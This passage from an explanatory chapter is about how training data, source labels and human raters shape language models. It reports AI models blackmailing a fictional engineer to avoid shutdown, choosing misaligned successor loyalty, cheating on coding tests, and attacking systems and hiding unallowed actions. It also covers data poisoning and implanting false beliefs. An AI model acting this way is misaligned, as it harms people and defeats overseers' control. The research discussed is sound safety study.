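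In a controlled test, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained three variants of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model from scratch. For one, they removed most text about AI, along with negative text about other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000. For the other two, they kept the natural text and added model-written documents, such as news stories, lecture transcripts and film plots, amounting to about 1% of the data. The AI systems in one variant's documents behaved badly in high-stakes situations, while those in the other's behaved well, often after considering the bad option and giving a reason for rejecting it.

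The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. The researchers held back another set, based on textbooks, to see whether the effect spread beyond those situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

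| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. A model that has read almost nothing about AI in difficult situations has no bad examples to follow, but it also hasn't read any explanation of why an AI system might turn down a tempting option. The stories of bad behaviour did less harm than one might fear, and none on the held-out questions.

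All four models then had the same fine-tuning, which included ordinary safety training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the unfiltered model. Perhaps it is easier to train a model out of a behaviour that it has learned to recognise. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points with the added text, and scores on some tests fell further. But the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, so part of the drop may be chance.

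Choosing between two written options is very different from doing a real task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a follow-up on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained a pretrained model further on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, showing good behaviour in one run and bad behaviour in another. A third run skipped this step. All three models then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

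On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In chat-based tests, the models trained on the two sets of documents mostly behaved similarly. The model trained on documents about good behaviour did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set, which suggests that the documents' subject mattered more than whether the behaviour in them was good or bad. In agentic tests, where the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI presents these as early results, and they cover only one kind of document, added at one point in training. Even so, they are a good reason not to expect the drop from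 45% to 9% to carry over to a deployed agent.

Anthropic has had more success with documents of a different kind. In tests in 2025, Claude 4 models and their competitors sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which then consisted mostly of chat. They argue that when the model was given tools and a dramatic plot, it relied on what it had learned from stories about AI during pretraining. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

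Researchers reduced blackmail in part by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably for reasons the narrator explains. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material rewritten as chat, perhaps because the model had learned most of its facts from documents. Most of the experiments fine-tuned existing models, so they do not show what the same text would do in pretraining from scratch.

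The same study shows how narrow the effect of training can be. Training the model on about 30 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test, with responses that refuse to misbehave, cut misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it reached about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A model trained on 3 million tokens of chat in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice improved as much on the test, and also did better in the audits. Much depended on the quality of the writing. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misaligned behaviour rose to 19%.

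Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), a later post from the same company, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who looked for the methods that generalised furthest, found several that hardly generalised at all, and warned that their tests could miss harmful behaviour in other situations.

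The experiments suggest that text about AI matters most where there is little later training. It made a large difference to Tice and colleagues' lightly trained models and to Claude in situations that its safety training had missed, but little difference to OpenAI's model, where further reinforcement learning affected behaviour in realistic tests more than the documents did. Explaining reasons also seems to help more than showing good conduct, although nobody has compared the two kinds of document on the same model with the same later training.

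### Why a source's share is not its influence

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding 1% of new text had a much larger effect than replacing the 9.3% of pretraining documents that their filter flagged. Timing also mattered. When the researchers added these good examples only in the last 1% of training, the new text made up less than 0.1% of the model's training data. After fine-tuning, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model with ten times as much of this text spread throughout training.

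For a single answer, a source's influence, or learned weight, can be written as:

influence = P(answer, trained with the source) − P(answer, trained without it)

A rare document can matter a great deal when nothing else in the training data covers its subject. Suppose the guidelines make up 0.1% of the medical assistant's training text. The assistant gives the right dose of a rare drug 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time when the developers retrain it without the guidelines. The guidelines' influence on that answer is then 60 percentage points. Their influence on the assistant's answer about the dose of paracetamol may be close to zero, because thousands of other pages give the same figure.

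A source's influence also depends on what else is in the data. If two websites carry the same guideline, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both keeps the model from learning it. Adding other text doesn't always weaken a source's influence. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful examples with little effect on their own can have more effect when mixed with harmless ones.

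This makes it risky to judge a source by reading it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screen for harmful content and still make a small model misaligned. Removing the visible examples of an unwanted trait also doesn't reliably remove the trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that filtering fine-tuning data this way often works surprisingly poorly, partly because models can pick up traits from the model that wrote the data. O'Brien and colleagues had an easier target, since facts about viruses mostly appear in documents that mention viruses, while a tendency to deceive has no such vocabulary to search for.

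## Labelling where training text comes from, and what models infer from the labels

Filtering and weighting determine which documents a model is trained on and how often, but the training text doesn't normally include their sources. Developers usually discard the web address before training, so a dosing table from a hospital and one from a forum both arrive as bare text. Some researchers have instead kept the address or added another kind of source label, which is text or a token attached to a document to identify where it came from. Labels can speed up training. They also let a model learn more from some sources than from others, even if nobody has marked which are better.

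### Putting the web address first

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried a very simple method, which they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". For the last 10%, the model trains on plain documents, so that it also works when a prompt has no label. If c is the label and x₁, x₂, … are the document's tokens, the loss in the labelled phase is

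L = −Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The only change from ordinary pretraining is the label c. The sum runs over only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the label in predicting them, but not to predict the label itself.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with source labels on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so labelling reduced the data needed by a third. Gains appeared in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three web datasets, although limited resources allowed only one run of each kind. Results varied by benchmark, with a rise of 5.2 points on one and a fall of 1.6 on another. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens predicted held-out text clearly better, so the labelled model had probably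 not learned everything the extra text would have taught it.

The model needed some plain documents in training to do well without labels. When Gao and colleagues labelled every document and then tested the model without labels, its average score fell to 50.3%. Mixing in 10% plain documents throughout training gave 56.4%, which was nearly as good as saving them for the end.

A user can also put a label at the start of a prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without a label, 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% after the address of a trivia site. Starting with Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely. The address can be invented, since labels designed to suit each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, also raised the average score. Trained this way, the medical assistant might state a dose more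 accurately after a hospital's address than after a forum's. The difference would come from which source the model imitates, and it could appear even if the model had learned equally well from both.

Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string to test whether the words in an address matter. The average stayed at 56.7%, so the model only needed to see which documents belonged together. They suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and concentrate on those, in effect setting its own data mixture. Or it may only organise what it reads more neatly, regardless of quality. The random-string test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model could learn what a group is like by reading its documents.

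### Which labels help

Results from other groups are less favourable. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They labelled 90% of the text and mixed the unlabelled 10% in throughout. In tests that put five worked examples before each question, the model trained with full web addresses as labels needed only 60 billion tokens to match the score that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Without the examples, the final averages were not clearly different, at 46.9% with addresses and 46.7% without.

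They also tried labels for educational quality and for topic and format, and found no benefit from either. Adding a quality score to the web address removed the benefit of the address. They couldn't reproduce the MeCo result. Their version averaged 46.7% with worked examples, the same as ordinary training, though they note that they used different data, a different model and different evaluation software. The evidence that web addresses help is fairly good, but the size of the saving seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

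A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality and topic labels can help after all if they are detailed enough. The first study rounded FineWeb-Edu's quality scores to whole numbers, leaving only three levels, and sorted documents into 576 combinations of topic and format. The second study kept the first decimal place of the quality score and used a language model to describe each document's topic and format in its own words. The researchers also tried placing the label after the document, so the model had to predict it. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training.

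| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, to one decimal place | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% | 47.3% |

These gains are small, but the researchers used three random seeds to repeat each configuration that beat ordinary training. Perhaps coarse labels add little because a model can work them out from the first sentence or two. Combining the address with the detailed quality score sped up early training but made no difference by the end.

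The last part of a web address often summarises the page, so a model can lower its training loss faster by copying words from the label. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the model has learned more, because they were measured without labels in the prompt.

*MAPLE* (2026), a study of news articles and questions whose answers depend on the country, also reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping labels on real web text during pretraining. It attributes most of this benefit to the web address, which can reveal both the country and the outlet.

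### When labels make a model worse

A label tells the model what kind of document is coming, so the model gets less practice at working this out from the text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages whose rules they controlled completely to show how much this can matter.

The researchers generated each "sentence" by starting from one symbol and replacing every symbol with two or three others, five times. At each level, they randomly picked one of two sets of replacement rules, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Depending on the run, labels identified the rules used at none, one, three or all five levels. In the labelled runs, half the training sentences had labels and half had blanks instead. The researchers then gave each model the opening of a sentence, without a label, and checked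 whether its continuation was grammatical.

With a five-token opening, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 7% for the model trained with three levels of labels and 0% for the model trained with all five. With a 25-token opening, their success rates were 82%, 88% and 83%, respectively. The average loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all the models, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the problem.

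The problem lies in one part of the calculation a model has to make when there is no label. If c stands for the possible sources, then

P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(next token | prompt, c)

Suppose the prompt is "The maximum daily dose of paracetamol is", and the next words are "4 grams" with probability 0.9 in hospital text and 0.3 in forum text. A model that estimates a 0.8 chance of hospital text gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, while one that estimates a 0.5 chance gives it 0.60. Training with source labels teaches a model the probabilities within each source well, but gives it less practice in estimating which source the text comes from.

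Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did little better than chance on models trained with three or five levels of labels, but much better on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had mostly disappeared. This may be why web addresses helped Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's model only when the prompt contained worked examples, which give more clues about the kind of text. But their model did no worse than an ordinary one on short prompts, so the danger for real text is probably smaller than the near-total failure in the grammar experiments suggests. Developers of a medical assistant should still test a model trained with labels on short prompts, such as a patient's one-line question.

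### Finding the useful documents in junk

These experiments all measured the model's overall performance, not whether it learned more from some labelled sources than from others. Evidence on that question comes from more artificial experiments, where the researchers know exactly what the model could have learned from each document.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people, giving facts such as birth date, university and employer, and estimated how many bits of this knowledge a model stored per parameter. A model trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit per parameter. They then made these useful biographies only one-eighth of the training tokens. The rest were junk biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, so many that the same person rarely appeared twice and the model could learn almost nothing about them.

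With junk in the training data, the model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but the amount it stored fell by as much as a factor of 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would mean a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million. When training continued until the model had seen each useful fact 300 times, it stored a third of what it had stored from 100 exposures without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored slightly less than it had without junk.

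Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that a model can identify knowledge-rich domains and prioritise them on its own.

The model got no explanation of the token, so it must have learned what the token meant during training. But Allen-Zhu and Li had already sorted the documents for it by putting the token on every useful one and on no others. They mention that giving each piece of junk its own unique token works as well, which suggests that the model mainly needs some way to tell the two groups apart. Their experiment had only two sources, whereas a web crawl has millions, many of them mixed in quality.

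"Useful" here meant only that a biography's facts were repeated, so a forum that keeps repeating one wrong dose would count as useful. Both kinds of biography came from the same sentence templates, and neither was truer. Junk that repeated the facts of just 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the model learned those facts quickly and had nothing more to store.

### Learning more from a source that was right before

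In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from new statements by a source that was accurate in earlier training than from new statements by one that was inaccurate. Their main model was Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

The researchers took 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, such as what they did and when they were born. They replaced each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz", and wrote "definitions" that link an alias to a name. Each definition begins with one of two tags, here called R and U, which stand for two sources. The tags were also random strings, so nothing in Pythia's pretraining could have made one seem more trustworthy.

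In stage one, the researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions and question-answer pairs, all as separate documents. Definitions tagged R were accurate. If one said "R xyz Cleopatra", the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra, so the answer to a question about what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions tagged U were wrong. If one said "U abc Socrates", the answers about abc were true of someone else, such as a person who lived in the United Kingdom. There were 1,000 people for each tag. The model could predict the answers better by using the R definitions, but the U definitions didn't help.

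In stage two, the researchers continued training on definitions of new aliases for new people, such as "R bgn Darwin" and "U qwe Curie". This time there were no questions and answers, so nothing in the training data showed whether either definition was right. They then asked the model about the new aliases. If it had learned the second definition, it should answer that qwe was a scientist.

The measure of interest is a difference in accuracy on these new aliases:

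effect = accuracy on aliases defined with R − accuracy on aliases defined with U

The effect was positive, and the researchers describe it as small but significant. It held across 20 repetitions, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people into groups. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, overall accuracy was lower but the gap between R and U was larger. This is implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how much the model learned from each source in the second.

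The training setup gave the two sources equal weight, with the same number of definitions, the same format and the same loss function. The model also learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, with practically identical training losses. But it made more use of the R definitions when it answered questions, a preference that a developer would not see in the loss curves. Stage two did not reward this preference, because that stage contained no questions.

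### What strengthens the effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the experiment in many ways, and some of the results matter for judging how far it applies to real training.

The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. That may be because smaller models contain too little information for the experiment to work, since a model needs the fact that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom before it can be trained to recognize that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and with questions about books and films instead of people. Results for T5, a model with a different architecture, were much less clear, and in one test the effect seemed to be absent.

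The effect also depended on how reliable the tags were in stage one. When R and U were each right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they matched the answers. The gap between R and U grew as the tags became more informative. When R was right 95% of the time and U was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the wrong R definitions more than the right U ones, even though the training answers showed which were right. So a model could readily absorb the rare mistakes of a website that is nearly always accurate, and someone who wanted to plant a false claim might first publish many true ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the related worry that a model could treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable because so many documents support one another.

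The effect weakened as the model processed more documents before each parameter update (a larger batch size), and it disappeared when a batch held nearly the whole dataset. But accuracy on everything else also fell, so it is hard to tell whether large batches suppress this effect in particular or just make the model learn less.

Word order mattered a lot. The results were clearest when the person's name came last, as in "R xyz Cleopatra". When the alias came after the name, the models mostly couldn't answer questions about the alias, and the direct naming test showed no effect. This fits a known weakness of language models: after training on "A is B", they often fail to produce "B is A". A model may therefore fail to learn from a source because of how the source words its claims, not because the model treats the claims as unreliable.

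One result is hard to explain simply as trust in R. The researchers gave some stage-two definitions a third tag that the model had never seen, and on the direct naming test the model absorbed these better than the R definitions. If stage one had taught it to favour R, the new tag should have come second. The model may have mainly learned to discount U, but this wouldn't explain why R did worse than an unfamiliar tag. The researchers say they don't know the reason. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the R definitions did come out ahead.

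The effect doesn't depend on pretraining. In a toy version, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question was whether that number was in a list of eight. A very small model, trained from scratch on only this data, showed a weak but statistically clear effect over 50 runs. The effect disappeared when the researchers supplied more questions about each alias, because the model no longer needed the definitions. They also found the effect in an image-recognition network trained on grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels in place of the tags. So the effect seems to be a fairly general consequence of how neural networks learn, although none of these experiments used natural text. The researchers list their use of toy datasets as a limitation.

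### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of an example is the list of numbers that says how to adjust each parameter to change the loss on that example. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. In the simplest form of training, a small step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

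−η (g_d · g_q)

The dot product g_d · g_q is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. In that case, training on the definition also improves the answer to the question. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without improving its answer to the question.

According to the gradient-alignment hypothesis, stage one makes the gradients of R definitions align better with those of their questions than the gradients of U definitions do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked this by computing the gradients for the new stage-two definitions in a model that had been through stage one only. The R gradients were better aligned, both by the dot product and by cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths. But the distance between the definition and question gradients was either no different for R and U or larger for R. The researchers think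 this is because the R gradients were also longer.

This describes the effect in more detail but doesn't fully explain it. If training on R definitions improves the answers more, some difference in alignment almost has to exist, but how that difference arose still needs explaining. The researchers point to earlier theoretical work, which found that training in small batches tends to settle where the gradients of different batches agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. Their own batch-size results fit this account, but they don't consider the matter settled because accuracy fell in all conditions.

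The other explanation is selective retrieval, which happens when the model answers. The model may store R and U definitions in slightly different ways and learn in stage one to retrieve only those stored the R way. New R definitions would then be stored in the way the model already retrieves.

The researchers tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They used it to predict, while the model answered a question about an alias, which tag had come with the alias's definition. The probe failed when the definitions were in the usual order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The effect appears with both orders, so the model probably doesn't work by recalling the tag and then using or ignoring the definition accordingly. A weaker version of the hypothesis remains possible, in which the model always retrieves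 from where R definitions are stored and gets only noise if the alias had no R definition. But then the probe should perhaps have been able to detect the noise.

A more intuitive reading is that stage one teaches the model that R means something like "is" and U something like "isn't". The researchers find this description helpful but doubt that anyone could have predicted the result from it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) goes further and treats the effect as a kind of inference to the best explanation. The model infers from scattered training documents that one source is reliable, because that would account for the answers it has seen. These accounts are compatible, since changes in the gradients could be how training produces something that works like an inference.

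### Documents that look credible

If models learn more from reliable sources, they might absorb a claim better when it comes from a famous university than when it comes from nobody in particular. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a larger study of how to give models false beliefs. For each false fact, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 documents that a model had written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then measured how firmly Llama held the belief.

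Claude revised the documents in four ways to vary their credibility. One version attributed the claims to well-known real people and institutions, another attributed them to plausible invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other signs of authority. These three produced about the same level of belief. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered belief somewhat on some tests.

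Even that drop may have little to do with credibility. The drop was largest on a test that shows the model highly technical descriptions, which resemble the original documents more than the plain-language ones. The rewriting also changed much more than a few names and often made the documents more generic. Other changes had much clearer effects. The model believed the false fact substantially more when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly. More varied documents led the model to apply the false fact more widely, though they made little difference when the researchers asked about it directly.

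Differences between this experiment and the one by Krasheninnikov and colleagues could easily explain why the results seem to conflict. Slocum and colleagues cite that work as their reason for running the test.

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What marks the source | A random tag | Names, institutions and style |
| Where the model could learn its reliability | Stage one of the experiment | Pretraining, if anywhere |
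| Text per new claim | One short definition, repeated | 40,000 varied documents |
| Result | Small, consistent preference for the reliable tag | No strong effect of names or institutions |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues controlled everything the model knew about the tags, so they can be confident that the tags' past reliability caused the difference. But their sources were unnaturally simple. Each source had a unique marker in a fixed place and, in the main experiment, was either always right or always wrong. On the web, an institution's name can appear in its own publications, in news reports about it and in hoaxes, so a mention of the name is much weaker evidence of whether the text is true.

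Slocum and colleagues used realistic cues, but they didn't establish that the model had learned to connect those cues with accuracy. Their result could mean that pretraining hadn't given the model a preference for credible sources, or that the model had one and it made no difference here. The second possibility is quite plausible because the models saw so much text. For the less outlandish facts, the models already believed them strongly after about 10,000 documents, so with 40,000, a credible source may have added little. All the documents for a fact also agreed, so the model never had to choose between two sources.

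In the usual version of their method, every document starts with the same marker, which keeps the false fact out of unrelated conversations. The marker is itself a source label, so if all four versions included it, the model could have treated the documents as coming from one source, whatever institutions they named.

Slocum and colleagues' work implies that developers can't rely on a model to reject a large, consistent body of false documents just because the documents come from no particular source. The result is less relevant to a single false claim on one website, which is closer to what Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied.

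### Towards natural text

Studies from 2026 come closer to real sources, but they mostly measure how a model judges text it is given. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text have built-in credibility ratings for real news brands. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models barely discount a suggestion from a source flagged as unreliable, and that a small discount appears only with later training. This is reason to doubt that pretraining alone teaches a strong general distrust of unreliable sources. Neither result replicates implicit meta-learning, because a model could rate a newspaper highly and still learn no more from its articles than from anyone else's.

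*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows that training can make a model rely heavily on ordinary prose inside a marker. The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about many invented facts, with the relevant fact inside a special marker at the start of each document, so the marked text was in effect always right about what followed. When they put a new false fact inside the same marker in a prompt, the model treated it more like something it had learned in pretraining, and this effect kept growing with the number of facts in the training data. On some tests, the method worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the model on each fact separately, but on others it fell short. The study did not include an unreliable marker for comparison, and it tested the new facts in prompts, not in further training data.

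A closer test of implicit meta-learning on natural text would use real websites with different records of accuracy. Developers could train one copy of the medical assistant on pages labelled with their true addresses, and another on the same pages with the hospital's and the forum's labels swapped. They would then train both copies on identical new claims about unfamiliar drugs, half under each label, and ask about those drugs with no label in the prompt. If the two copies' answers favoured opposite labels, the difference would have to come from what each copy had learned about the labels, because the new claims were the same.

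## Choosing and weighting human raters

After pretraining, developers recruit people to judge a model's answers. They screen these raters, write guidelines for them, decide who judges what and combine their ratings. Each step affects whose judgement the reward model learns, even when it looks like routine quality control.

### Recruiting raters

OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in unusual detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI wanted a team small enough to work with closely, and acknowledged that the team did not represent everyone who would use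 the model.

Developers have since disclosed less about their raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found reports on major models virtually stopped describing raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found nothing in Google's reports on its early Gemini models about how the company trained or screened raters.

Open datasets are more informative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers recruited people from 33 underrepresented countries for PRISM. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset from Meta, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of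 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgements come with a written explanation.

The same study shows that varied raters can't teach a model much if all the answers they see are alike. A grieving rater who would like a religious reply, for example, can't express that preference by choosing between four secular ones. The researchers asked 15,000 people to choose between answers to everyday prompts. The answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or religious values or secular ones, and in whether they put security or personal autonomy first. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy, a position that matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one. When the researchers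 asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%.

The benefit of demographic balance is less clear. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters' demographics significantly affect their preferences, so an average score can hide disagreement between groups. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), in which 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, found similar choices across all the demographic groups it recorded. People can disagree widely without dividing by age or gender, so a demographically balanced team may still have a narrow range of views.

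### Screening for agreement

OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model answers, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. They also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded, with a rough cut-off of an average of 6 out of 7. Finally, the researchers asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because the law prevented OpenAI from hiring by demographic group.

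Three of these tests reward candidates for judging as the researchers do. A candidate who disagrees with the researchers too often supplies no comparisons, so their source weight is zero, like that of a web page removed by a quality filter. The researchers therefore teach the model through the people they hire, even if they never label a training example themselves. OpenAI's paper says that the model was aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

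Screening raters is common, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts and agreement between raters as the two standard criteria. Agreement with experts makes good sense for questions about drug doses, where the expert is much more likely to be right, but it is harder to justify for the tone of a condolence message.

The InstructGPT results suggest that screening made little difference on ordinary tasks. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the raters predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. But only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive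 content, where the researchers' views were most likely to matter.

Raters are sometimes right when the researchers' standard is wrong. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the dataset's reference summary. The researchers checked 143 of these judgements, and in 20 of them the raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. Screening raters for agreement with the reference summaries would have excluded people who read carefully.

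### What the guidelines teach

A mistake in the guidelines can influence every rater, so hiring more raters doesn't average it out. Guidelines often include examples as well as rules. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves.

While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers also answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, which influenced the data in a less visible way.

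InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that this was partly because the guidelines told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one doesn't know. The researchers didn't test this by changing the instruction, but a developer could do so by giving two similar groups of raters the same answers and different guidelines.

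### How much one answer should count

Even with good guidelines, some raters choose more reliably than others. Researchers usually describe this with the following choice model:

P(i over j) = exp(βU_i) / (exp(βU_i) + exp(βU_j))

Here U_i and U_j are the utilities of two answers, or how good they really are, and β is the rater's rationality parameter. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better answer. Raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in utility. If β = 1 for every rater, this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which developers usually use to train reward models.

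Suppose two answers about a drug dose have a utility gap of 1. A casual rater with β = 0.5 picks the better one 62% of the time, and a pharmacist with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. If casual raters make their mistakes independently, the majority vote of five is right 72% of the time, and matching the pharmacist would take about 45 of them.

Each answer should count in proportion to its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In this model the log-odds equal β times the gap, so they are 0.5 for a casual rater and 3 for the pharmacist. The pharmacist's answer therefore offsets a lead of six among the casual raters. If five casual raters choose B and the pharmacist chooses A, A is still ahead by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so it has a 62% chance of being better.

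If all six votes counted equally, B would win five to one. Over many such questions, the equal vote would be right 81% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The developers would do better to ignore the casual raters and use only the pharmacist's answers.

Pooling also distorts the scores that a reward model learns. If half the comparisons come from casual raters and half from pharmacists, the pooled raters pick the better answer 79% of the time when the true scores differ by 1 and 86% when they differ by 2. A reward model that treats them as one person with β = 1 will learn gaps of about 1.3 and 1.9, so doubling the true gap increases the learned gap by only about 40%.

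A developer can also give some raters extra weight by accident. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs and four make 6, so counting every pair equally would have given the longer ranking six times the weight. OpenAI's formula divides by the number of pairs, which avoids this.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The simplest way to measure reliability is to mix in questions with known answers. Often there are none, because the developers are asking people precisely because they don't know which answer is better. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this situation, which can be simplified for comparisons as follows:

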